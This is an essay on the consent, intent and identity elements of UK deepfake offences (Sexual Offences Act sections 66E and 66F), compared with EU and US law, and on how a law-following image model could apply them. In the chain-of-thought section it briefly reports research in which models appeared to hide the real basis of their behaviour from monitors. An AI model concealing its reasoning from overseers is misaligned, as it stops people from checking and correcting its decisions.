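# Consent and intent in deepfake offences: what an AI system cannot verify

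## The elements of a deepfake offence and what an image model can observe

A sexual deepfake is a picture or film, made or altered with software, that appears to show a real person naked or in a sexual act that no camera recorded. Many legal systems now make it a crime to create or share one without that person's consent. Image models, which are AI systems that produce or edit pictures on instruction, can make such a picture in seconds. The person giving the instruction (the requester) types a few words and perhaps uploads a photograph. The person whose likeness appears (the depicted person) usually takes no part in the exchange and may never learn of it. Whether a crime occurs depends largely on whether the depicted person agreed and what the requester believed about that. The model's only information about either is what someone claims.

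Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements, which are the facts a prosecutor must prove before a court may convict. Conduct is what the accused does, and a result is what that conduct causes. A circumstance is a state of affairs at the time of the act, which the accused may have done nothing to cause. A mental element is the accused's intent, knowledge, recklessness or lack of a reasonable belief. If someone throws a stone to break a neighbour's window, the throw is the conduct, the broken glass is the result, the neighbour's ownership is the circumstance, and the intent to break the window is the mental element. If the window belonged to the thrower, the act would not be ordinary criminal damage, but a bystander's film of it would look the same.

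### Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003

England and Wales have a creation offence, which is complete once the image exists, whether or not anyone else sees it. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added it to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* as section 66E, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February 2026, after complaints about the delay. According to the law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, the controversy over sexualised edits made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, finally prompted the government to act.

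A person (A) commits the offence in section 66E if A intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another person (B), B does not consent to its creation, and A does not reasonably believe that B consents. The statute does not label these elements, but creating is the conduct and an image with certain features is the result. By contrast, the companion offence of requesting such an image, in section 66F, requires no result, so it is complete on the request even if nobody makes the image. The circumstances in section 66E are that B is a real person other than A and that B does not consent. The mental elements are the intent to create the image and the absence of a reasonable belief in consent, which depends on both what A believed and whether the circumstances justified that belief.

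The offence has no other mental elements. Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister who took the measure through the House of Lords, said in February 2025 that it would have "no additional mental elements" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). A prosecutor therefore does not have to show that A wanted to humiliate B or to gratify himself. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains further intimate-image offences that were not yet in force in July 2026, but it does not change the elements of section 66E.

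The offence defines the image by how it appears. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, but must not be solely a photograph or film of them. It must also appear to be of an adult and to show the person in an intimate state. The definition excludes a line drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph. It also excludes an image whose subject looks under 18, but other, more serious offences cover sexual images of children. Magistrates try the offence and can impose a fine, a prison term of up to six months (51 weeks if a provision of an older Act is brought into force), or both.

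Even when the prosecution has proved every element, A can escape conviction by proving that he had a reasonable excuse for creating the image. The prosecution must make the court sure that consent and reasonable belief in consent were both missing, whereas A must show that he more likely than not had a reasonable excuse. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), the defence is expected to apply only in "very rare scenarios" and is extremely unlikely to help anyone who makes an image of apparent sexual activity.

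In the Lords debate of 12 May 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), Lord Ponsonby said the defence might cover covert police operations and a small number of genuinely satirical images that are not sexually explicit. He argued that without the defence, the offence would probably fail a challenge under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A defendant who claimed that an image was art or satire would need evidence, and the court would decide.

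Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, the Conservative peer who had campaigned for the offence, thought a general defence was unnecessary and risky. Citing advice from the barrister Lord Pannick, she said courts must already read statutes compatibly with the Convention as far as they can. She also feared that prosecutors would misunderstand the defence, and cited a finding by Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, that only 4% of offenders in image-based abuse cases faced a charge. The government had argued that technology companies need the defence to test their own models with forbidden prompts. She replied that they could test with pictures of people who consent, and proposed narrow defences for such testing and for political satire. Lord Ponsonby responded that nobody can foresee every use of a changing technology. The general defence stayed, and the Secretary of State must publish a review of it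 within two years of commencement.

Her narrow version would have been somewhat easier for a machine to apply, since a closed list at least specifies which claims are relevant. Under an open standard of reasonableness, relevance has to be decided case by case, usually from what the requester says about himself.

### What reaches the model

An image model in an ordinary chat can observe only the prompt, any picture the requester uploads, the rest of the conversation, and its own output. The requester takes the role of A below, although it is disputed who "creates" an image that a model generates.

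| Part of section 66E | What a model can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional creation | The wording of the prompt and of any follow-up edits | What the requester meant by vague or coded words |
| Appears to be a photograph or film | The style of its own output | Nothing that the test requires |
| Appears to be of an adult | The impression its output gives | The person's true age, which this test does not ask for |
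| Appears to show an intimate state | Its own output, beside any uploaded picture | Whether the uploaded picture is a genuine photograph |
| Of another person | A name in the prompt, a face in the upload, a likeness to someone famous | Who the requester is; whether an unfamiliar face belongs to anyone |
| No consent | The requester's statement, or a message he uploads | The depicted person's mind; whether the message is authentic |
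| No reasonable belief in consent | What the requester says he believes and did to find out | What he does believe; whether he took those steps |
| Reasonable excuse (for the accused to prove) | The purpose he states and the content of the image | His real purpose, his occupation, the evidence a court would hear |
| Later use (not an element here) | Any plan he mentions | Where the image goes after delivery |

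The table has a row for later use because the separate sharing offences depend on it. The provider, the company that runs the model or puts it on the market, can move some entries from the right-hand column to the middle one, for instance by checking a requester's identity or collecting consent directly from the depicted person. It also has its own legal reason to take care. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a generator of purported intimate images, with a defence for those who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use.

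The intimate content of the output is the element a model can check best, because it depends on how the image looks and the model can examine the image before the requester receives it. The definition, in section 66D, is also unusually concrete. An intimate state covers an act or thing that a reasonable person would consider sexual; exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts; and urination, defecation and the personal care that goes with them. "Exposed" includes body parts that are covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. It also includes parts hidden by a hand, an object or a digital blur, if the hidden area is similar to or smaller than what underwear would typically cover, so a black bar of that size does not take an otherwise nude picture outside the definition. The definition excludes whatever people ordinarily see in public, except breastfeeding, so it probably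 excludes ordinary swimwear on a beach.

Some judgement remains, mostly in the reference to a reasonable person. There is modest evidence that language models can imitate this standard. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models' views of what is reasonable were very close to those of human subjects. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost. Other studies found differences, some of which varied with the model. The leading example concerned negligence, and its result may not carry over to whether a pose is sexual. Still, this is a classification problem, and a developer can measure and reduce the errors.

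Under one exception, altering a photograph of a person does not count as creating a purported intimate image if the altered version shows no person or intimate detail that was missing from the original. Someone who uploads a real nude photograph and asks for a different wall behind the sitter commits no offence under section 66E, though other laws may apply. A model can compare the two pictures well enough, but it cannot be sure that the first one came from a camera, and the exception as worded covers only changes to a photograph or film.

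These checks are limited because an intimate image is not wrongful in itself. A nude of an invented person can meet every visual criterion, and so can one that the sitter commissioned. A perfect nudity classifier would flag every image that section 66E covers, but it would also flag many that the section does not cover and could not tell them apart.

### Why these elements trouble a law-following model

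O'Keefe, Winter and their co-authors use the term law-following AI for agentic systems designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, stresses that such a system should refuse even when the illegal act would serve the person giving the order. The proposal concerns agents that plan and act with some independence, and a bare image generator does much less. However, a chat assistant that decides whether to pass a request to an image tool does face the choice the proposal describes, and "law-following model" here means a system of that kind.

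Such a model must work out when to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues say it has to judge whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law", and should probably consult human lawyers in some situations. A lawyer would be little help with section 66E, because the rule takes only a few minutes to read and the remaining doubt is whether a particular woman consented.

Participants at the workshop also discussed having a model predict what a court would decide. But a court would hear evidence from the depicted person and see the messages on the requester's phone. It might do so long afterwards, since prosecutors have up to three years from the offence to bring a case, but must do so within six months of having enough evidence. The model has only the requester's account and must answer at once. It also has no burden of proof to settle who loses when a fact stays unknown. Section 66E allots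 that burden between prosecution and accused at trial, but gives no rule for a model deciding whether to make the picture. The model would grant nearly every request if it presumed innocence as a court does, and almost none if it required proof of consent.

This difficulty is separate from the better-known one that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, which is that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems themselves. Even if philosophers and judges settled what a model can intend, the model still could not verify what the requester believes or what the depicted person wants.

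### Four requests

The missing fact is not always the same one, and four requests show how it moves.

In Request A, an adult uploads a photograph, says it is of herself, and asks for a nude version. If she is telling the truth, there is no offence under section 66E, and consent is irrelevant, because the image is not of "another person". If the photograph shows her flatmate, there may be an offence, and consent may matter. The model cannot verify whose face it is, because it can observe the photograph but not the user.

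In request B, a man uploads a colleague's photograph, asks for a nude, and says she agreed. The model can accept his word that the image shows someone else. But she may have agreed, he may have good grounds for mistakenly believing she did, he may believe it without good grounds, or he may be lying. Only the last two can make him guilty, and he could type the same sentence in all four cases.

Request C is a text prompt, with no upload, for a nude of an invented woman, and the resulting image resembles an actress. The requester may have meant no real person, or may have described the actress's features closely to avoid typing her name. It is also unclear whether a resemblance makes the image one "of" the actress. A model might well notice a famous face in its own output and could then withhold the image. It would be much less likely to recognise the face of a private person.

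Request D, from an artist, is for a nude satire of a serving head of government. The person is real and recognisable, and nobody supposes that consent was given or sought, so there is little doubt about identity or consent. An obvious caricature in ink falls outside the section, while a photorealistic nude falls within it. For a photorealistic nude, the outcome depends on whether the artist has a reasonable excuse. Baroness Owen told the Lords that the government had defended the excuse with examples such as photorealistic satire of a person on the toilet or in boxer shorts, and ministers thought an excuse for apparent sexual activity extremely unlikely to succeed. A nude that shows no sexual act falls between these cases, and the debate did not settle whether the excuse would cover it. At trial the artist could bring earlier work, a commission or a gallery's letter as evidence. The artist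 could upload the same material to a model, but the model would have no way to tell whether it was genuine.

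## Who commits the offence when a model makes the image

Suppose the colleague in request B did not agree, whatever the man says, and the model makes the nude picture of her. Section 66E punishes a person who "creates" such an image, but the Act does not define the word. The requester typed a sentence and the software generated the image, so he may have created it, or he may only have asked for it, which is a separate offence under section 66F. The model cannot be guilty of either offence, because both apply only to a person. But a law-following model still has to work out whether making the picture would be illegal if the law applied to it.

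### The requester as creator

Section 66E probably applies to the requester, because he picked the woman, supplied her face, asked for nudity and ran the program. Similarly, a photographer takes a picture even though the camera does the optical work. The section's wording supports this reading too, since it exempts some alterations of a real photograph from the meaning of "creating", and the exemption would be pointless unless altering a photograph normally counted. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, describes the offence in its guidance *Rape and Sexual Offences* as aimed at sexually explicit AI deepfakes, most of which the offence would miss if typing a prompt did not count as creating.

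Politicians have described both the user and the model as creating the image. In an interview for the Inter-Parliamentary Union's website (IPU, 2026), Baroness Owen said that with generative AI "anyone can create an intimate image of another person". According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that people had used Grok to create and share deepfakes. Two months earlier, the government had replied to a question in the Lords that "Grok is creating degrading non-consensual images" (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Computer-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). These remarks are not strong evidence of what the section means, because all three came after Parliament had passed the Act and none was about its wording.

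The best argument against treating the requester as the creator is that Parliament made requesting a separate offence. If a man asks a friend to make a deepfake, he has requested it and the friend has created it. A court would have to decide whether an image model is more like the friend or more like photo-editing software. Unlike a model, the friend can refuse for his own reasons and can be imprisoned if he agrees. Even if a court did compare the model to a helper, the requester might still be convicted of creating the image, because English law has long convicted people who act through an innocent agent, such as a child too young to be guilty, as if they had done the act themselves.

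Intent is easy to show in request B because the man asked for a nude. It would be harder to show if he had asked for a beach picture and the model had removed more clothing than he wanted.

### The requester as asker

Section 66F describes prompting a model better. A person commits this offence by intentionally requesting a purported intimate image of someone else, in general or specific terms, without that person's consent to the request and without reasonably believing that they consent. The offence also covers asking that such an image, if anyone makes one, include or leave out something in particular. In its explanatory notes of May 2025, the UK Government gives the example of someone who responds to an offer to make images of a person by asking for particular underwear or a particular sexual act. Telling a model to change the pose in a picture it has just made looks much the same. A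 nod, a thumbs-up or a payment in response to an offer can also count as a request.

Under section 66F(4), a request must be either "directed to a particular person or persons" or available to one or more people without being directed to anyone in particular. The list appears to be closed, because subsection (4) uses the word "are", whereas subsection (3) uses "include", which leaves room for other examples. A prompt that goes only to a chatbot therefore seems to fall outside the offence, because a chatbot is not a person.

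A prosecutor could argue that a prompt typed into a hosted chatbot is directed to the company that runs it. "Person" in an English statute normally includes a company, and the prompt arrives on the company's servers, where its system acts on it. The offence applies wherever in the world the recipient is, so it could cover a prompt sent to a provider based in California.

But nobody at the company reads the prompt before the image exists, and the government's notes refer to a "person who is being requested to create the image". All the examples in the notes involve people dealing with other people, including a post on a large forum and a poll in which several people vote for the same picture. The argument also has the odd consequence that the same words would be a request when typed into a company's website but not when typed into a model on the user's own laptop, because that prompt is sent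 to nobody.

The prosecution has an easier case if the man types his instruction to a chatbot publicly, underneath the colleague's photograph on a social network. Other users can read it there, so he has arguably made a request available to people generally. The defence would answer that he was asking only the chatbot.

Parliament has already written an offence that needs no recipient. The CPS guidance *Communications Offences* explains that sending a grossly offensive message over a public network is a crime under section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 as soon as the message is sent, whether or not anyone receives it. Under the Malicious Communications Act 1988, the prosecution must prove that the message went to another person, and a blog post may not be enough. Section 66F is wider than the 1988 Act because a general post can suffice, but its definition of a request still depends on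 there being people to receive it.

The CPS guidance on sections 66E and 66F is a short paragraph that does not address whether a prompt is a request. Settling the question would take a ruling on appeal, because a conviction in a magistrates' court does not set a precedent. Until then, the safer view is that a private prompt to a chatbot may not be a request under section 66F.

Whether a prompt counts as a request matters little when the model makes the image, because the user is probably guilty of creating it and the two offences carry the same maximum penalty. It matters more when the model refuses. If the prompt was a request, the user committed the whole offence by sending it, even though no image was made. If it was not, the user has probably committed no offence under either section. The user cannot even be guilty of attempting to create the image, because the Criminal Attempts Act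 1981 does not extend to offences that only magistrates can try. The reason for the model to refuse is the same either way, but the provider might treat its record of the conversation differently if the record were evidence of a completed crime.

### The model as a notional actor

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which set out the law-following proposal in full, argues that the law should treat advanced AI agents as "legal actors". A legal actor can perform actions of its own in the eyes of the law and owes legal duties, but need not have any rights. Young children are already in the reverse position, with many legal rights and few duties.

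An obvious objection is that a model is a tool, and nobody prosecutes a tool such as a knife. One reply is that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. The comparison partly fits request B, since a model can withhold a picture as easily as that knife could retract its blade. But unlike the knife, which can perceive the intended murder, the model cannot perceive whether the colleague agreed.

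Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI also worried repeatedly that calling the system an actor may draw attention away from the company that built it, as O'Keefe and colleagues record in the proceedings. The article answers that developers and users stay responsible, and that developers should have a duty to make their agents follow the law. In request B, that answer works only if someone enforces the duty. Otherwise a provider could blame the requester for lying and the model for accepting the lie.

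The choice of actor also changes whose belief counts. If the requester is the creator, the court asks whether he reasonably believed that his colleague consented. If the model is treated as the creator, the same test applies to the model. A requester who lies about consent does not believe his colleague consented, but the model might, at least in whatever sense a model can believe things. The requester would then be guilty of an offence that the model, judged on its own, had not committed. A law-following model also has to refuse illegal orders, so it must consider whether the requester would be committing an offence as well as whether it would be committing one itself.

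### Whether a model can have the mental element

Many people doubt that models can believe or intend anything. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite for this objection, hold that AI systems lack intentions. If they are right, a model might seem unable to commit an offence with a mental element, even notionally, and a law-following model might seem to have no such offence to avoid.

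The article offers two replies. The first is that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it. Developers train such dispositions into their models, and a system could have them without feelings. The second, practical reply is that the law attributes states of mind to companies because doing so is useful, whatever philosophers think of the practice, and could do the same for AI agents if that protected people better than refusing to. The workshop participants leaned towards the practical view. In the organisers' poll, most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, which means attributing whatever mental state best explains and predicts behaviour. Many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

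The practical reply is stronger here because it does not depend on settling what a model is. But it requires a method for deciding which mental state to attribute, and the article suggests several without committing to any.

One method infers a model's mental state from its inputs. Courts already infer what people knew and wanted from the surrounding facts. A rule for AI might treat a model as "knowing" any information that someone entered while using it, and treat users' instructions as evidence of what it intended. In request B, this easily establishes intent to create an intimate image, because the user asked for one and the model produced it. Consent is much harder to establish, because the input "she agreed" could mean that the model knows she agreed or only that it knows the man says so. On the first reading, anyone could give the model a belief in consent by typing those two words.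 The second reading is surely right, but it leaves open whether the model should have believed him.

Another method is to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. If the model wrote in its reasoning for request B that the claim of consent was probably false, and made the picture anyway, that would be good evidence that it did not believe there was consent. A note accepting the claim would be weaker evidence that it did. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, and that the absence of guilty reasoning should not count for much. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Katalina Hernandez Delgado goes further, citing research in which models appeared to hide the real basis for their behaviour from the people monitoring them.

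Interpretability researchers try to connect the mathematics inside a model to concepts that people understand, and their work could provide a better check. With good enough tools, an investigator might find that the model had internally represented the man's claim as a likely lie, whatever its written reasoning suggested. That would matter a great deal in assigning blame to the developer. Such tools are still a hope, however, and even a perfect reading of the model would reveal only its estimate of whether the woman consented.

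The article also suggests letting a court weigh all of this together with the developer's instructions and the behaviour the developer had tolerated. In request B, it would then matter that a provider had watched its model accept thousands of similar claims and done nothing. This resembles an approach the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for companies, and it seems the most sensible way to judge a model after the event. It helps less beforehand, when the model has to decide whether to make the picture.

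### Judging the act alone

Perhaps the mental element can be left out for AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues consider an offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A human is guilty only if he knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is. Even if an AI agent can have no such state of mind, it can make a false statement, and an agent that never makes one while seeking someone's property will comply with the law. They argue that the public should care more about whether agents make harmful false statements than about whether agents are morally to blame. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest ensuring that AI does not carry out acts the law is meant to prevent.

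Removing the mental elements works fairly well for false statements because an agent can reduce the risk by checking a claim before making it, or by making a narrower claim that it has already checked. Section 66E is different because, even without its mental elements, it forbids making an intimate image of another person only when that person does not consent. Lack of consent is a circumstance, not a mental element, so the agent still has to find out whether the colleague agreed.

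The table applies each reading to the four possible situations behind request B, assuming that the requester counts as the creator and has no reasonable excuse. The last column uses the reasonable-person test described below, adapted to consent.

| What is true | The requester under section 66E | The model, judged on the act alone | The model, under the reasonable-person test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed | Not guilty | No violation | No violation |
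| She did not agree, but he had good grounds for thinking so | Not guilty | Violation | Violation if a reasonable person would have expected her not to consent |
| She did not agree, and he believed it without good grounds | Guilty | Violation | As above |
| She did not agree, and he is lying | Guilty | Violation | As above |

Judging the act alone also makes the law stricter, because the second row becomes a violation even though a human in the requester's position would have committed no crime. The model can now be wrong in more ways, and it has no more information than before.

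Human law already has offences for which a reasonable mistake is no defence. According to CPS guidance, when someone is charged with sexual activity with a child under 13, the prosecution has to prove only that the activity was intentional and that the child was under 13, for instance with a birth certificate. A reasonable mistake about the child's age is no defence. This puts the risk of a mistake on the adult, who is expected to avoid sexual activity with anyone who might be under 13.

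### Presuming non-consent or asking what a reasonable person would expect

A model could respond in the same way, by presuming that the depicted person does not consent until evidence shows otherwise. It would then refuse Request B, because the only evidence is the man's claim and he has the most reason to lie. It would also refuse a similar request from a man whose wife really had asked him for the picture. A liar would gain nothing from a better story, and the model would no longer have to guess who is honest. The requester would need evidence from the depicted person herself, and unless the provider can collect it, the model would in practice refuse every request of this type.

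The presumption of non-consent reverses the burden of proof that section 66E puts on the prosecution. This is reasonable because a wrongful refusal only deprives the user of a picture, while a wrongful conviction can put an innocent person in prison. But the presumption is hard to reconcile with one of the main arguments for law-following AI, that laws passed by an elected parliament are a more legitimate guide for AI than a company's own values. A developer that builds the presumption into its model has decided that the model should refuse many requests that Parliament chose to leave lawful.

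In the same article, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the alternative that an agent might count as having committed an offence if it did the forbidden act and a reasonable person, with the agent's information and abilities, "would have expected the harmful consequence to result". This wording suits harms that result from the act, such as a victim losing money because of a false statement. But the colleague either has or has not consented when the request arrives, so non-consent is not a result of making the picture. The test therefore has to become whether a reasonable person would have expected that the colleague did not consent.

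That version has some merit. Under it, the model has to use the information it has, including details that count against the man's story, such as requests earlier in the conversation for nudes of three other colleagues. It can also treat a plausible request differently from an implausible one. But it is far from clear what "expected" requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 requests like B lack consent and the model cannot tell which. If "expected" means "thought more likely than not", a reasonable person would not expect non-consent in any one of them, so a model that followed the test literally would make all 1,000 pictures and wrong 300 people. A model that presumed non-consent would avoid wronging those 300 but would turn away 700 people who had permission. A human asked once might reasonably give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, but a model gives the same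 answer to everyone who types the same thing.

A lower threshold would help, and the proposal's own standard of "undue risk" would supply one, since a three-in-ten chance of making a sexual image of someone against her will is surely undue. But with a threshold that low, the test would give nearly the same result as the presumption whenever the only evidence is the requester's word.

The workshop proceedings contain two further reasons for caution. First, a model asked what a reasonable person would expect may rely on statistical patterns in who tends to make such requests, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a system that refuses a man something it would grant a woman could break discrimination law. Second, ordinary human conduct may be too low a standard. One proposal discussed there would judge an AI unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the average for all people and AI systems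 doing the same thing. This would be a poor test for sexual deepfakes, because a model could do better than the average maker of such images and still harm a great many people.

Section 66E does not decide between the presumption and the reasonable-person test, and Hernandez Delgado's criticism of the law-following proposal is strongest here. She argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that a system which follows only the letter of the law may find ways around its purpose, while one that follows the spirit has to make the value judgements that law-following was meant to avoid. The letter of section 66E does not apply to the model at all. The section's purpose is to protect the colleague's say over sexual images of herself, but that does not determine how many honest requesters a model should turn away to protect her. O'Keefe and colleagues do allow for a separate criminal code for AI agents,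 with objective tests in place of mental elements. Parliament could use such a code to set the threshold, which the developer otherwise has to choose.

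## Whether the image shows a real, identifiable person

Consent matters only if the image shows a real person who could give or refuse it. In request B, the man calls the woman in the photograph his colleague, so the image shows a real person. In request C, the requester asks for a nude of an invented woman, but the output closely resembles an actress, so the model has to determine whether the image depicts a real person.

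Under section 79(5) of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, an image of a person generally includes an image of an imaginary person, so an adult who makes a child watch a computer-animated sex scene cannot argue that the characters do not exist. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 excludes the creation offence (section 66E) and the requesting offence from this rule, so neither covers a photorealistic nude of an adult who does not exist. However, such an image looks the same as a photorealistic nude of a real stranger.

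### The legal tests

Under section 66E, the image has to look like a photograph or film, and it has to look like B. Parliament did not specify whose viewpoint applies to either requirement, although it chose a reasonable person's for deciding whether an act is sexual. A court would probably ask how the image looks to an ordinary viewer who knows B's appearance. It could hardly require that somebody recognised her, because the maker may never share the image.

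The Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law, recommended in 2022 that the law cover altered or created images that appear to be an intimate image of a person. Its recommendations, reproduced in the blog post *Sexting* (2022), also included that a court deciding whether an image is sexual should look only at the person depicted and ignore outside factors, such as where or how someone shared it. If courts take the same approach to identity, a caption will not turn an image of an anonymous body into a picture of B. A tattoo that her friends know would count for more, because it is part of the picture and makes the body look like hers.

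The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. (A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.) The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Unlike section 66E, it applies to marketing or using a system, and the individual image matters only as evidence of what the system does.

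Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, explains that "realistic" means the person's face, voice or body must appear in a credible, real-life manner. The setting need not be credible, so a realistic nude of an actress on the moon still qualifies. The body also need not match her real one. Without this rule the ban would achieve little, because a program that removes the clothes from a person in a photograph can only estimate what the body underneath looks like.

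The regulation adds no definition of "identifiable". Under EU data protection law, a person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for instance from a name or a physical feature, using means that people are reasonably likely to use. If courts borrow that definition, recognition by a few workmates will be enough, and a caption might be too. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, but consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so any official reading is still provisional.

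The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish certain "digital forgeries" of an identifiable individual. The individual must appear in the image in whole or in part, and their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, must be "displayed in connection with" the image. The Act is the clearest of the three texts on bodily marks, but it is less clear on whether a name counts. The phrase "displayed in connection with" could cover a name posted beside the image, but the Act's examples are all features of a person's appearance, and courts often read a general phrase in light of its examples.

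A digital forgery must also be indistinguishable from an authentic depiction of the individual to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. It is unclear how much this reasonable person is assumed to know about the individual. A forged nude that lacked a woman's surgical scar would fool a stranger but not her husband. It would be strange for the case to depend on the scar, so the reasonable person is presumably someone unfamiliar with her body. Visible errors expose a more serious gap in the definition. Read literally, it could exclude a picture that gave her a sixth finger, however recognisable she was and however humiliating the image.

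A label reading "AI-generated" raises the same problem if it counts as part of the whole. The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act*, drafted to let victims sue over such images, has a nearly identical test but adds a clause on labels, disclosure and context, evidently so that a forgery is still covered when it is labelled.

The table sets out how the three tests would probably treat particular features. Where it has "arguable", the wording supports either answer.

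| Feature | Section 66E (England and Wales) | AI Act ban (EU) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must recognise the person | Not specified; probably an ordinary viewer who knows how she looks | Not specified; perhaps anyone with ordinary means of finding out | Not specified; the reasonable person judges only authenticity |
| A recognisable face | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| A distinctive tattoo, no face | Probably enough | Probably enough | Enough |
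| A voice alone | Not enough, because a film is a moving image | Enough, in realistic sexual audio | Probably not enough, because the depiction must be visual |
| A name or caption with an anonymous body | Probably not enough | Arguable | Arguable |
| A highly realistic pencil drawing | Outside the test | Arguable | Outside the test |

Whether the ban covers the pencil drawing is arguable only in the EU, because the regulation's only test is whether the depiction is realistic. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies and non-realistic art, and a meticulous portrait is none of those. A provider with users in all three places would be wise to treat the drawing as if the ban applied.

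The American Act also has a removal procedure that largely avoids the identity problem, because the person depicted identifies herself. A woman who finds a forged nude of herself on a platform can send a signed request, and the platform must take the picture down within 48 hours. An image model receives no such identification before it generates a picture.

### Resemblance, mixtures and the dead

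The English definition depends on appearance, so in request C an unmistakable likeness probably makes the picture one "of" the actress, whatever the requester had in mind. But the offence requires that he create such an image "intentionally", and someone who wanted an invented woman and received a familiar face did not mean to create an intimate image of the actress. If he notices the likeness and then asks for a more explicit pose, he can no longer say that about the next picture.

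EU law treats the user similarly, since the ban on use does not cover accidental generation. But if ordinary prompts for an invented woman keep producing nudes with the same actress's face, a provider without reasonable safeguards may be in breach even though no user asked for her, because the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible.

Lookalikes show how much the English offence relies on intent. Suppose an identical twin takes a nude photograph of herself. The photograph appears to show her sister but doesn't, so under a literal reading of the offence it is a purported intimate image of her sister. No sensible court would convict her, either because she did not intend to create a picture of her sister or because she plainly had a reasonable excuse. The same reasoning should protect a consenting model who happens to resemble an actress, but not a man who picks that model so that people will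 think they are seeing the actress. Their pictures could be identical, and in a chat the only sign of the man's intent might be a request to copy the actress's hairstyle from a particular film.

Whether a composite shows a real person depends on how the images were combined. If a requester puts one woman's face on another woman's body, the picture shows the woman whose face was used. It may also show the other woman if she has a recognisable tattoo, in which case the consent of both is relevant. An even blend of ten faces will usually not resemble any of them closely enough to pass as a photograph of that person, but a blend of two may resemble both. Researchers on passport fraud have found that a single morphed portrait can pass an automated check against each of the people in it. A man who uploads pictures of two colleagues and asks for "a mix" could therefore get a nude that their coworkers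 would recognise.

Naming a fictional character can amount to naming an actor. A photorealistic nude of a television heroine shows the face of the actress who plays her, so it depicts a real person even if the request names only the character. The likeness is weaker if the actress wears heavy prosthetics in the role. An animated character doesn't have an actor's face, but she may have an actor's voice, and realistic sexual audio in that voice could fall within the EU ban.

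The dead are probably outside section 66E. The Sexual Offences Act uses the words "dead person" when it means a corpse, as in section 70, which suggests that "person" alone means somebody living. "Natural person" in the EU regulation probably has the same limit, since EU data protection law does not extend to the dead. The American position is less certain, because publication must either be intended to cause harm or actually cause harm to the individual, and only the second condition specifies who must be harmed. Someone who posts a forged nude of a dead woman to torment her widower intends harm, so the case would depend on whether she is still an "individual" under the American Act. A model could not even verify a requester's claim that the woman has died.

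### What the requester supplies

An uploaded photograph is the strongest evidence that a subject is real. Most photographs of faces show someone who exists, and someone who wants a picture of an invented woman rarely needs to upload a face, though a game designer might upload a generated portrait of a character. Some image generators attach a watermark or a signed record of origin to their output, which a provider could check for. But a synthetic picture can still show a real person. A man could generate an innocent, fully clothed portrait of his colleague, then upload it elsewhere with its genuine mark of AI origin and ask for a nude.

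A name is better evidence of what the requester wants than of what the picture will look like. A famous name is good evidence of both, because the model has probably learned the face from many captioned photographs. If the requester names a woman who is not a public figure and uploads no photograph, the model has no face to copy and will draw a generic woman. That picture may not appear to be a photograph of her, and section 66E may not apply to it. The request is still a bad sign, because the requester may upload her photograph next or post the generic nude under her name.

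A description such as "the serving prime minister" or "the actress who played the queen in" a particular series can identify one person as precisely as a name. A filter that searches prompts for listed names will miss both, but a language model with ordinary general knowledge should catch them. The model's task is harder when the requester builds the likeness over several turns, asking for a narrower chin, then a gap in the teeth, then a mole above the lip. No single instruction identifies anyone, but together they show that the requester already has a particular face in mind. That face could belong to a character he has imagined in detail, so the pattern alone is a better reason to examine the output closely than to refuse.

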